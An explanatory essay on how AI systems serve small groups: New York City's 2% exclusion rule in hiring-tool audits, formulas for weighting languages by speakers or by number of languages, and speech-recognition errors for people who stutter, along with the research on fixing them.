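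The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) that disability, sexual orientation and religion are difficult to estimate from limited information and that people may not feel comfortable disclosing them. A hiring tool could also affect people with different disabilities in different ways, so a single impact ratio for all disabled applicants could hide a severe problem for some of them.

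The notice that employers must give offers these applicants some help, because it has to explain how to request an alternative selection process or a reasonable accommodation under other laws. But DCWP's rules do not require employers to provide an alternative process, and applicants may have no way of knowing that the tool is likely to misjudge them.

### Enforcement and the clause today

Many employers may never publish an audit. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. Not all such software falls under the law, and employers have wide latitude to decide whether theirs does. BABL AI warned in its comments on the draft rules that an employer could avoid an audit by showing recruiters other information alongside the tool's score and arguing that the score was not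 the main factor.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

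DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reported that the department received only two about these tools during the period. The number may be low partly because complaints didn't get through. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department.

Complaints protect small categories especially poorly, because a woman the tool rejects sees only her own result and may have few others to compare it with. DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better complaint handling, written procedures and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

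The department has since taken a tougher public position under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) described the department's larger budget, additional staff and new research and analytics division. The law firm advised companies to list the automated employment decision tools they use.

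The 2% clause still appears to be in force. In July 2026, DCWP's page for the rule listed no changes since the version adopted in 2023. Stricter enforcement could make more employers publish audits and include the numbers for categories they leave out of the ratio calculations. But an employer that followed every rule could still omit the ratio for the 17 women in the city's example, and an employer that published it would not have to change the tool.

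## Language technology: counting speakers or counting languages

Under New York's clause, the impact ratio can be left out for a category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Group size can also affect a ranking by degrees. Researchers have a formula for language technology, meaning tools such as machine translation, speech synthesis and chatbots, in which the number of people who speak a language can count fully, partly or not at all. The world has roughly 6,500 languages, far more than anyone can serve at once. Companies often order them by market tier, but a government or a research funder may want a better reason for choosing which to work on first.

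### One formula for both ways of counting

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, proposed a measure of how well a technology serves the whole world. It starts with utility, which is a system's performance in a language divided by the best possible performance. Utility is 0 for a language with no working system and 1 for a language with a perfect one. The measure averages utility over all languages, giving each language the weight

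n^τ / (sum of n^τ over all languages),

where n is its number of speakers and τ (the Greek letter tau) is a number from 0 to 1. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to one. The overall score is

M_τ = sum of (weight × utility) over all languages.

At τ = 1, a language's weight is proportional to its number of speakers, so every speaker counts equally. At τ = 0, every language counts equally, because any number raised to the power of zero is 1.

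In an invented example, one language has 100 million speakers and a utility of 0.8, and another has 1 million speakers and a utility of 0.1.

| τ | Weight of the large language | Weight of the small language | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 91% | 9% | 0.74 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.45 |

Each speaker of the small language counts ten times as much as a speaker of the large one at τ = 0.5, and 100 times as much at τ = 0.

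To decide which language to work on, a team can multiply each language's weight by its missing utility, which is 0.2 for the large language and 0.9 for the small one. At τ = 1, the result for the large language is 22 times that for the small one. The large language still comes first at τ = 0.5, although that value sounds like an even compromise. The small language comes first only when τ is below about 0.33.

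### From Mandarin to Warlpiri

Blasi and colleagues applied this to published results for six tasks. When they counted speakers, the languages with the most to gain were Mandarin, Hindi, Spanish and others that technology already serves fairly well, because even a modest shortfall adds up across hundreds of millions of speakers. Intermediate values of τ moved up languages with many speakers and much poorer technology, such as Amharic, Yoruba, Bengali and Thai. Giving more weight to the number of languages shifted the list to those of small indigenous communities, such as North Sami in northern Europe and Warlpiri in Australia.

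Machine translation from English scored about 0.25 when counting speakers but about 0.005 when counting languages, because published results covered only 101 languages. The standard tests for question answering covered 17 languages.

The formula is little help in choosing among the languages with no technology at all. They are missing the same amount of utility, so they rank strictly by number of speakers at any τ above zero, with the smallest last, and tie at τ = 0. A funder who wanted to start with small languages would need another reason to pick Warlpiri over thousands of others.

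### Wealth predicts research better than numbers do

Giving every speaker equal weight would help many neglected people compared with what researchers do now, even though it sounds like a rule that favours the strong. Blasi and colleagues found that a language's economic weight predicted the number of papers on it with clearly smaller errors than its number of speakers did. The two predictors overlap a good deal, since languages with more speakers usually have larger economies behind them.

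Their estimate of economic weight is rough. Nahuatl has 1.7 million speakers, about 1.3% of Mexico's population, so they assigned it 1.3% of Mexico's GDP. This assumes that Nahuatl speakers are as well off as other Mexicans, and the method probably overstates the economic weight of poor minorities.

Translation research shows the same pattern. In a ranking based on population, Bengali came fourth among languages that need translation to and from English, and German came 23rd. Yet Blasi and colleagues found 25 studies of translation from German into English and 33 in the other direction, compared with two from Bengali into English and none from English into Bengali. Researchers also had little academic incentive to widen their coverage, because papers covering more languages did not attract more citations.

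### Models per language in 2026

A newer count suggests that large groups are still poorly served. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted the models available for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main website where developers share AI models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers in France, had as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million speakers, most of them in Nigeria. Chittagonian, a language of Bangladesh with about 13 million speakers, had one model. Nigerian Pidgin and Wu Chinese, with at least 80 million speakers each, had ten models each.

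Among languages with at least one model, speaker numbers explained about 30% of the variation in model counts (on a logarithmic scale). A language with ten times as many speakers had, on average, only about twice as many models. Differences in available text explain some of the remaining variation. *BYOL* (2026) notes that Icelandic has a strong web presence, while Saraiki and Kituba, which have millions of speakers, do not. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) makes the same point about Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers.

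Developers' tastes also affect which languages get technology. Occhini and colleagues recall that Microsoft released a translation system for Klingon, a language invented for a television series, in May 2013, when Somali, Cantonese and Igbo had no machine translation.

Small languages are still poorly served. Only 6.8% of Australia's languages and 14% of those in the United States had even one model, compared with 14.7% in Nigeria. But some small European languages have far more models than their size would predict, including North Sami, which Blasi and colleagues had listed among the languages that researchers had largely ignored. Occhini and colleagues credit the European Union's support for minority languages, and if they are right, the neglect of small languages is partly a policy choice.

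The number of models for a language measures effort, but not whether the models work. Many models are also listed as supporting hundreds of languages that they handle badly, so a language can appear to be covered when its speakers have nothing useful.

### What current systems can do

Tests from 2026 show that models cover many languages but translate some of them poorly. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, had models translate a passage out of English and back, then scored how much of the meaning survived. A score above 80 usually means a translation is fit for use. Leading open models scored above 88 on languages with plenty of digital text and below 50 on languages with little.

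They also found that common multilingual tests are a poor guide to language ability. Six models' scores on a translated mathematics test correlated closely with their scores on an English mathematics test, but hardly at all with users' ratings of the models. This is a problem for any measure built on utility, because if the test mainly measures mathematics, a language's utility can rise without its speakers getting clearer answers.

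Users may not be able to tell when a model handles their language poorly. In *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which languages they supported. Llama 4 Maverick listed anywhere from one language to 183 across 20 wordings of the question. When tested in 203 languages, the models attempted an answer more than 94% of the time on most tasks but were right much less often. The researchers machine-translated the prompts, so poor translations may account for some of the errors. In longer pieces of writing, the models were about equally good at staying in the requested language, except in the languages with the least data, where some did much worse than others.

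Europe's languages again seem better served. In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) had nine models play word and dialogue games in 30 languages, including all 24 official languages of the European Union. The two commercial systems beat every open model in each official language, even where public web text was about 10,000 times scarcer. So a shortage of web text need not mean poor service. Equal service would still take more work, since the median non-English language cost 31% more to run than English and scored 10% lower.

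The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compared how three popular models performed on languages from different world regions, in tasks such as translation and reading comprehension. African languages had the lowest average with every model.

### Adding a measure of inequality

A score weighted by speakers can rise while small languages gain nothing. Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, therefore report it alongside the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when all languages get the same performance and close to 1 when one language gets everything. If y₁ to yₙ are the performances in n languages, sorted from lowest to highest, then

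G = (1/n) × [n + 1 − 2 × (sum of (n + 1 − i) × yᵢ) / (sum of yᵢ)].

For the two invented languages, with utilities of 0.1 and 0.8, the Gini coefficient G is 0.39. If the small language's utility rises to 0.4, G falls to 0.17, while the speaker-weighted score rises only from 0.793 to 0.796.

G needs the speaker-weighted score as a check, though. If the large language's utility dropped from 0.8 to 0.1, G would fall to a perfect 0. Closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off while helping no one is called levelling down. The speaker-weighted score would show the loss, falling from 0.79 to 0.10.

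Khanuja and colleagues applied both measures to English and 22 officially recognised Indian languages. On the task of finding names in text, one model's average was almost ten points higher than another's, but its Gini coefficient was only 0.01 lower, at 0.59. They concluded that models were raising the average by improving results for languages that were already better served.

Missing tests explain much of this. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, only three of the 23 languages had test data, and the other 20 counted as zero. A model that did equally well in all three would have a Gini coefficient of 20/23, or 0.87. The actual figures were 0.87 and 0.88, so even a much fairer model could hardly have improved them. Khanuja and colleagues recommend building test sets for all languages as a first step.

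The researchers' most useful result for anyone with a budget is about how to divide labelled examples, which people have to write or mark up by hand, among languages. An algorithm added each example in whichever of seven languages would most improve the two measures combined, and it ended up close to an equal split. With 1,000 examples, one model's speaker-weighted score was 71.3 out of 100 when all the examples were in Hindi and 74.1 with an equal split. Hindi has by far the most speakers, but the first few hundred examples in a neglected language help more than extra ones in Hindi. A second model did slightly better with Hindi alone at 1,000 examples, and better with the equal split at 5,000.

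Counting every speaker equally is therefore compatible with spreading the money across languages. But even the smallest of the seven languages, Malayalam, had more than 35 million speakers. The experiment doesn't show whether examples in Bodo, which has 1.6 million, would have been worth the money.

### What a compromise value rewards

Song, Cui and colleagues (2023) tried to turn the formula into an incentive with *GlobalBench*, a collection of public rankings, one for each task. Each ranks researchers by how much their new systems or datasets increase the weighted utility of the world's languages. GlobalBench also lists the most under-served languages to show where work would count most. For this list, Song and colleagues chose τ = 0.4 to balance counting speakers against counting languages.

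Large languages came first anyway. The top three were Mandarin, Spanish and Arabic for machine translation, and Mandarin, Western Punjabi and Wu for finding names in text. The invented case helps explain this. At τ = 0.4, a language with 100 million speakers has more than six times the weight of one with a million, so the smaller language needs a far larger shortfall to overtake it.

A language can also look badly served on these lists because nobody has submitted results for it. Mandarin topped the translation list because GlobalBench had no results for translation from Mandarin, although good systems existed. Punjabi and Wu are more convincing entries, since they had been overlooked in existing collections of tests.

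Systems for finding names in text scored 0.4489 when languages were weighted by number of speakers and 0.0067 when all languages counted equally. They covered 60 of the 6,671 languages on the list, so even perfect systems for all 60 would have scored only about 0.009 by languages. Adding a set of African languages noticeably raised the score by languages, and later adding a set of more widely spoken languages noticeably raised the score by speakers. Publishing both scores at least lets a funder see which kind of progress a project has made.

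### Judging a model by its worst language

Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, address the common problem of choosing between models when, for example, one does better in ten languages, another does better in three, and they tie in two. Researchers usually pick the model with the higher average, often without giving a reason. Choudhury and Deshpande suggest picking the model that scores higher in its worst language, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls. Some researchers apply a similar principle when training models, but Choudhury and Deshpande use it only to choose between finished ones.

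They reanalysed published results for several models, and the choice sometimes changed. The table compares two of the models, XLM-R and MMTE.

| Task | XLM-R: average | XLM-R: worst language | MMTE: average | MMTE: worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 72.6 | 15.9 | 72.3 | 43.1 |
| Answering questions | 65.1 | 31.9 | 58.1 | 49.9 |
| Finding names in text | 65.4 | 1.3 | 58.3 | 3.9 |

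For tagging parts of speech, choosing MMTE lowers the average score by 0.3 points and raises the worst language's score by 27, which looks like an easy decision. For answering questions, it lowers the average by 7 points and raises the worst score by 18, and reasonable people could disagree about whether to choose it. For finding names, it lowers the average by 7 points and raises the worst score only from 1.3 to 3.9, and the system is useless in that language at either score. A team that followed the rule here would make speakers of other languages worse off with almost no benefit to speakers of the worst-served one.

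Choudhury and Deshpande advise checking for outliers before applying the rule, because a very low score may come from an unreliable test. They also give an argument for the rule that does not depend on fairness. Under certain assumptions, a team that doesn't know the right weights for an average, and prepares for the least favourable ones, would make the same choice as the rule. The disagreement over τ is much like this uncertainty about weights.

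The rule cannot rank models across all the world's languages, since every model would score zero in some of them. It works only for languages that have a test, and most small languages don't.

### Whether languages or speakers have the claim

Choudhury and Deshpande point out that these comparisons can treat a language either as a group of people or as an entity with its own vocabulary and grammar. If it stands for people, the technology should be judged by how useful it is to them. A predictive keyboard may help them far more than a program that labels parts of speech. Most research takes the second view, scoring every language on the same tasks and averaging the results.

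Parfit's argument that each counts for one is about people, so it supports τ = 1, which weights each language by its number of speakers. Only the speakers of a language can suffer from a bad translation. Counting languages equally also gives people oddly unequal weight. If one language has a billion speakers and another has 1,000, each speaker of the smaller language counts a million times as much as each speaker of the larger.

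The result then depends on where linguists draw the boundaries between languages. Hindi has 58 dialects, according to Khanuja and colleagues. If linguists reclassified each as a language, Hindi's total weight at τ = 0 would rise 58-fold without any change in how people speak or how well technology serves them. At τ = 0.5, splitting a language into four equal parts doubles its total weight. Splitting makes no difference only at τ = 1.

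Lowering τ is also a poor way to help people who are worse off. Priority weighting, which counts a benefit for more when it goes to someone worse off, would favour speakers of Nigerian Pidgin because technology serves them badly. A low τ reduces their weight because there are 85 million of them, and raises the weight of Icelandic speakers. Someone who cares about the worst-served people could leave τ at 1 and apply priority weighting directly to utility.

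Still, there is a case for counting languages. When one disappears, its speakers' descendants lose songs, stories and ways of talking that no translation tool can give back, and utility per speaker does not include that loss. Occhini and colleagues cite the United Nations declaration that recognises indigenous peoples' right to revitalise, use, develop and pass on their languages. That right does not get weaker when fewer people hold it. This is a good reason for a public funder to set some money aside for small languages before allocating the rest by number of speakers, though it doesn't mean that every language should get the same budget.

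### People who speak more than one language

All these measures add up speakers, so people who speak several languages can be counted more than once. Khanuja and colleagues counted first, second and third languages, which gave nearly 1.6 billion speakers for India, where the 2011 census recorded about 1.2 billion people. GlobalBench counts only first languages. This avoids double counting but leaves out the many people who speak languages such as Swahili as a second language. Occhini and colleagues included second languages, partly because many people grow up with more than one language and have no obvious first.

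Bilingualism can also change how much good a project does. Suppose that 900,000 of the million people who speak the small invented language also speak the large one, and so can already use a tool with a utility of 0.8. If a team raises the small language's utility from 0.1 to 0.8, the formula at τ = 1 counts a million people as helped, but only 100,000 of them had no alternative. Bilingualism weakens the comparison between Wu and other large languages more than the one between Breton and Igbo. Most Wu speakers can read and write Mandarin, so the figure of ten models for Wu does not mean that 80 million people lack usable language tools.

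The 100,000 have the most at stake, but a count of speakers doesn't identify them. Getting medical advice only in a language one barely understands is a more severe harm than having to switch to a second language. A team would learn more by surveying which languages people can comfortably use for a given purpose than by improving its estimate of n. Bilingual speakers also have a smaller but real complaint, because they have to set aside their own language whenever they use a tool that works only in the larger one.

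### Whether small communities want the technology

A language can rank high on a priority list even if none of its speakers have asked for help. Occhini and colleagues built an index of languages' readiness for AI development, based on data, internet access and economic conditions. They found 597 languages that seemed ready but had fewer than three models or other language technologies. They stress that readiness does not imply demand, and that only direct work with a community can establish what it wants.

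A community may want technology in a different language from the one a funder has in mind. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) explains that Indigenous people often use different languages for different purposes. Tools may be more useful for some contact varieties (those that developed through contact between languages, such as Aboriginal English) than for others. The paper observes that Indigenous people are less likely to start language technology projects, set their goals or control their budgets. A funder who lowered τ to help Warlpiri speakers could therefore end up paying outsiders to build something the speakers have little use for.

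Waiting for perfect consultation also has drawbacks. *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (2025) reports a survey with more than 800 responses from 35 of Indonesia's 38 provinces. Respondents were enthusiastic about AI and prioritized finding information and machine translation, though they worried about privacy, bias and the use of public data for training. Those who knew the technology thought it more important, so people with little experience of it may want it less, or may not yet know what it could do for them.

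According to the study, communities often stop supporting revival efforts once a language is close to disappearing. Mandarin speakers will still be able to benefit from a better translation system in ten years, but by then it may be too late to record a language with 50 elderly speakers. A funder could therefore reasonably put the recording project first, provided the speakers want it, without deciding that each of them counts for more than a Mandarin speaker.

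## Speech recognition for people who stutter

A speech recogniser can work much better for some speakers of a language than for others. About 1% of people stutter, or roughly 80 million worldwide. They may repeat sounds or words, stretch a sound out, or have a block, a pause in which the next sound won't come. Researchers have measured the recognition errors this causes and the effects of several fixes, so this case shows what helping a small group can require and who else gains or loses.

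### What 1% of speakers do to an average

The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate. Researchers compare the software's transcript with a correct one and calculate

word error rate = (S + I + D) / N,

where S is the number of words the software got wrong, I the number it added, D the number it left out, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. If someone says "set a timer for ten minutes" and the software writes "set set a time for ten minutes", it has added one word and got one wrong, so the rate is 2/6, or 33%.

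Suppose a speech recognizer's error rate is 5% for fluent speakers and 20% for people who stutter. If people who stutter are 1% of speakers, the average error rate is 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 20% = 5.15%. Closing the gap would lower the average to 5%. A team could reach the same average by cutting fluent speakers' error rate from 5% to about 4.85%, a change hardly anyone would notice.

### What Apple found in 2022

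In an Apple study, *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 61 people who stutter. Of the 59 who had used a voice assistant, 61% said they would use it more if it didn't cut them off, and 58% said it didn't understand them well enough. About 32% used one daily, compared with an estimated 57% of the US public. If the 32% rate held for everyone who stutters, they would be only about 0.6% of daily users, and an average over recorded commands would give them even less weight.

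Better recognition wouldn't persuade everyone to use a voice assistant. About 37% did not want other people to hear them talking to a device, and 22% said that speaking took too much physical effort. Still, 87% of all participants were at least somewhat interested in an assistant that could understand them accurately.

The researchers also had 91 people who stutter record commands and short messages. A speech-language pathologist rated a stutter as mild if it disrupted up to 5% of a person's words, moderate for 6% to 20%, and severe above that.

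| Severity | People | Word error rate | Commands leading to the wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 25 | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| Moderate | 44 | 13.6% | 7.3% |
| Severe | 22 | 49.2% | 18.4% |
| All | 91 | 19.8% | 9.3% |

The software worked about as well for people with a mild stutter as for the general public, but it got roughly half the words wrong for people with a severe stutter. The overall error rate of 19.8% doesn't show this difference, and it depends on how many people at each level of severity took part. Wrong actions were less common than wrong words because assistants can often guess a command from a garbled transcript, but this doesn't help someone dictating a message.

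### Three inexpensive repairs

Lea and colleagues then tried three changes to Apple's existing software, tuning them on recordings from 50 of the participants and testing them on the other 41, all of whom had a moderate or severe stutter.

One change made the assistant wait longer before treating a command as finished. The standard setting cut off 23.8% of the group's commands, against a target of 3% for the public. The mildest adjustment reduced this to 4.9% but raised the typical delay before the assistant stopped listening from 0.45 seconds to 1.67. The strongest reduced it to 0.8%, with a typical delay of 3.1 seconds.

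The other two changes dealt with wrong words. Making the software rely more on which phrases are likely, and less on the raw sound, cut the word error rate from 25.4% to 12.4%. Deleting repeated words and fillers from the transcript alone cut it to 18.1%, and doing both cut it to 9.9%. The share of people with a rate below 10%, which some researchers suggest as the point where assistants become usable, rose from 49% to 66%, which left about a third of the group without usable accuracy by that standard.

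Waiting for general progress in speech recognition may help people who stutter less than a company's making changes for them. Lea and colleagues ran all 91 people's recordings through Apple's older models, and the error rate fell from 29.5% with the 2017 model to 19.9% with the 2022 one, a drop of about a third in nearly five years. The two changes to word recognition, which used recordings from 50 people, cut errors by 61% in their test group. The small size of the group did not make this repair expensive. However, the tests used short recorded commands, and the researchers had not yet tried the changes in a working assistant.

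### Newer systems

Later models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Sridhar and Wu (2025), in *J-j-j-just Stutter*, tested OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, on 2,621 podcast clips. The large-v3 version had a word error rate of 42% on stuttered speech and 23% on fluent speech. The previous version's rates were 49% and 23%. The clips were three seconds long, which probably raised all the rates.

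Whisper's transcripts also sometimes included words the speaker hadn't said. This happened in 14% of stuttered clips and 3.3% of fluent ones with the older version, and in 2.9% and 0.9% with the newer version. Some of the added words were insulting. When one speaker repeated a sound in the word "earth", the newer version output "oink" six times. Word error rate counts these as ordinary mistakes, although an insulting transcript is surely worse than one missing a few words.

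Both researchers stutter, and this improved the data. Sridhar corrected the labels on more than a quarter of the clips, often because earlier annotators had confused stuttering with the ordinary hesitations of someone thinking.

In *What Counts as an Error?*, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) compared 11 openly available models on interviews with people who stutter. Scored against the words each speaker meant to say, the best model, Nvidia's Canary, had a word error rate of 13.9%, and Whisper large-v3 had 16.1%. The study had no fluent comparison group, so these figures do not show the gap between people who stutter and fluent speakers. When they scored the models against every sound the speakers made, Canary's rate rose to 22.0% and a different Nvidia model came first with 17.2%. Someone dictating an email may want the repetitions removed, while a speech therapist needs them, so even for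 this group's speech, the best model depends on who is using the transcript.

People who stutter have also built datasets themselves. StammerTalk, a Chinese-speaking community, helped collect 50 hours of Mandarin speech from 72 people, which *Our Collective Voices* describes as the first stuttered speech dataset in that language. In *Learning from Real Stuttering* (2026), training on both real and computer-generated stuttering reduced one recent model's character error rate on Mandarin from 12.3% to below 4%.

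The University of Illinois runs the Speech Accessibility Project (2026), the largest effort to collect impaired speech, with support from large technology companies. The project began recruiting people who stutter only in May 2026, in partnership with the non-profit AImpower.org. Its earlier recordings came from people with Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome, cerebral palsy, stroke or ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses muscles. ALS is far rarer than stuttering, so group size does not explain why stuttering came later.

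Contests using those recordings have produced large gains. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning team had a word error rate of 8.1%, against 17.8% for an unadapted version of Whisper. In the next contest, which used a different test set, the system described in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) reached 11.7%, against a baseline of 21.5%. These results suggest that similar data could improve recognition for people who stutter, but they don't measure that improvement.

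### From repeated commands to lost jobs

The best evidence is for the mildest harm, which is that voice commands fail. Lea and colleagues measured how often this happens, and their participants described the frustration. One said that an assistant seemed impatient, which made them feel rushed and made their speech worse. Each failure may waste only a few seconds, but someone who has to repeat three commands a day repeats more than 1,000 a year.

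Evidence on phone systems is thinner. *Lost in Transcription* (2024) mentions difficulty refilling prescriptions through automated phone lines, citing earlier work. The Apple results make such problems plausible. If a phone check asked five questions and cut off 23.8% of answers, independently of one another, about 26% of callers would get through without an interruption, compared with 86% if it cut off 3%. Depending on how the company designed the check, interrupted callers might have to repeat an answer or might lose access to an account.

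In a survey by the hiring software company Greenhouse, about 63% of US job seekers said AI had interviewed them (Burleigh, 2026). *Fine-Tuning ASR for Stuttered Speech* (Mujtaba and Mahapatra, 2025) reports that a small version of Whisper had a word error rate of 22% on recordings of 18 people who stutter answering typical interview questions. An employer that scored such transcripts would be judging applicants partly on words they never said.

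Nobody has shown how often people miss out on jobs because of such errors. For *Surveilling Suitability* (2026), Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues spoke to 19 disabled job seekers, who feared that these systems would penalise unusual speech and behaviour. But only nine had done an AI interview, and only one reported a speech-related disability. In one account of a related case, D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman, writes that Intuit denied her a promotion after an automated assessment.

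A team that scored only measured harms would give failed commands a high total and failed interviews a total of zero. The zero would be a mistake, because it would reflect a lack of testing. Vendors could fill this gap by adapting the name test that OpenAI used on ChatGPT. Fluent speakers and people who stutter would give the same answers, word for word, and the vendors would check whether their interview scores differ.

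### Whether repairs help everyone

A curb cut is the small ramp where a pavement meets a road. It lets wheelchair users cross, and it also helps people with prams and suitcases. The curb-cut argument is that work for a small disabled group often benefits everyone. If so, a team that counts only the benefit to that group will undervalue that work.

The best test in speech recognition found no harm to other users, but almost no benefit to them either. Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024), in *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, added about 1,200 hours of speech from people with speech disorders to roughly 100,000 hours of Google's training data. Errors on disordered speech fell by a third, and for people with severe disorders the word error rate fell from 48.1% to 31.3%. On typical English speech it stayed at 13.5%. It rose to 13.6% only when the researchers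 weighted the new recordings very heavily, which also made recognition worse for people with mild disorders. A repair that does so little harm to other users is worth making even if they gain nothing. But people who stutter were only about 4% of the speakers in the added data, so the result mostly concerns other conditions.

Studies differ on how training with computer-generated stuttering affects recognition of fluent speech. *Stutter-TTS* (2022) found a trade-off between accuracy on stuttered and fluent speech. *Stuttering-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition for Indonesian Language* (2026) found that a model trained only on stuttered speech also did best on fluent speech. This supports the curb-cut argument, but some of the gain may come from extra training in Indonesian.

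A more patient assistant has a clearer drawback, which is the extra waiting. If 10,000 of a million commands came from people who stutter, Apple's mildest adjustment would prevent about 1,900 cut-offs among them, assuming they were like the people in the test. If everyone else also had to wait 1.2 seconds longer per command, their extra waiting would total about 336 hours, or nearly 11 minutes for each cut-off prevented. But the standard setting also cuts off about 3% of other people's commands, or nearly 30,000. If the adjustment prevented half of those too, the wait would be just over a minute for each cut-off prevented, and most of the people it helped would be fluent. Lea and colleagues did not measure the benefit to fluent speakers.

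The company can avoid most of the downside by letting people choose how long the assistant waits, as the researchers suggest. Some phones already let users hold down a button while they speak, which stops the assistant from cutting them off. All 27 survey participants who had used this feature found it useful.

Repairs for one small group may also help other small groups. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) notes that people with dementia need pauses to plan what they are saying, and that assistants mistake these pauses for the end of a turn. An assistant that waits longer before responding might therefore help them as well as people who stutter. A team that ranks each group separately could put both near the bottom of its list and miss that they need the same repair.

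### Many disabilities, many small groups

Fairness tests usually assume that members of a group have something relevant in common. Trewin, in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018), argues that this assumption works poorly for disability because disabilities vary so much in type and severity. A dataset may include disabled people but too few with any particular type and severity of disability for a model to learn from.

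An average over "disabled users" can hide the people a system serves worst. Suppose a speech recogniser has 10,000 disabled users. Of these, 9,700 have disabilities that don't affect their speech, such as wheelchair users, and their word error rate is 5%. The other 300 have severely impaired speech, and their error rate is 50%. The average for all 10,000 is 6.35%, only slightly above the rate for the larger group.

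Grouping people by diagnosis is of limited help because people with the same diagnosis can face different speech recognition errors. In Apple's tests, people who had more blocks tended to get cut off more often, while those who repeated parts of words tended to have more wrong words in their transcripts. Two people with equally severe stutters may therefore need different fixes. Pooling test results across disabilities can mislead for the same reason.

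Severity can matter more than diagnosis. When Nguyen and colleagues grouped speakers by condition, their adapted model got between 4.8% and 8.6% of characters wrong. They also grouped speakers by how badly an unadapted recogniser transcribed their speech, and tested a similar model on sentences it had not seen in training. Its error rates ranged from 1.9% in the group the unadapted recogniser transcribed best to 30.6% in the group it transcribed worst. Adaptation helped the latter group most, removing 41% of its errors. But several other changes that had no overall effect made results worse for people with slow or severely impaired speech.

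### Adapting the model to one person

Personal adaptation does not require dividing speakers into groups. The developer trains a model further on one person's recordings, so it does not matter how many others speak the same way. Mujtaba and Mahapatra compared this with adapting a model to people who stutter in general. The table gives word error rates for the 18 people they recorded.

| Model | Read prompts | Interview answers |
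|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 33.9% | 22.2% |
| Adapted to other people who stutter | 16.1% | 18.4% |
| Then adapted to the speaker's reading only | 13.6% | 31.9% |
| Then adapted to both kinds of the speaker's speech | 9.4% | 9.8% |

Models adapted to individual speakers did best, and a dozen recorded prompts were enough to greatly improve recognition of read speech. But a model adapted only to someone's reading did worse on their interview answers than an unadapted model. People tend to stutter more when they speak freely, so an app that adapts only to a few sentences read aloud could become worse at recognizing its users' everyday speech.

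Other people need to record far more. Huber, Kernahan and Waibel (2026), in *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech*, worked with one person whose condition affects the muscles used in speech. The word error rate was 15.8% with 1.4 hours of recordings and fell to 9.7% only with more than 22 hours. In *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026), a man named Paulo recorded 765 sentences, and the word error rate was 12.4%.

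This moves much of the work from the company to the user. If a million people each recorded for 10 minutes, they would spend about 167,000 hours in total, whereas Apple tuned its repairs on speech from 50 people. Tobin and colleagues point out that recording can be especially hard for people whose condition affects their reading, movement or stamina, and that a personal model may become less accurate over time. In their comparison, adding disordered speech to the general training data cut the error rate from 28.8% to 17.5%, while personal models lowered it to 11.3%. Doing both makes sense, since a better general model helps people who cannot record themselves and gives everyone else a better starting point for a personal model.

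A company could instead offer a special model for everyone who stutters, but it would need to know who they are. *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (2021) cites a warning that identifying them becomes an "ethical minefield" if software infers the disability from a person's behaviour. Letting users choose the model avoids that inference, though they may still have to reveal a disability they would rather keep private.

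Personal adaptation is also least useful where the harm may be greatest. People who stutter can train the assistant on their own phone, but they can't train an employer's interview software or a pharmacy's phone line, which have to recognise speech from people they haven't been trained on. Those organisations need a better general model or another way for people to respond, such as typing or talking to a member of staff.

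## Training for the worst-served group instead of the average

Developers usually train a model to reduce its average loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) points out that this weights each group by its share of the training data, which can be accidental. Its medical example groups patients by the combination of tests they had, so a group's size depends on which tests doctors happened to order.

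If group g has share p_g and loss L_g, ordinary training minimises

sum of (p_g × L_g) over all groups.

Worst-group training minimises

the largest L_g of any group,

which does not depend on how big the groups are. Suppose one model is wrong for 4% of a group that makes up 90% of users and for 30% of everyone else. A second model is wrong for 7% and 12%. The first has the lower average error, at 6.6% against 7.5%, but the second has a much lower worst-group error. Choudhury and Deshpande used this principle to choose between finished language models, and it can also guide the training itself.

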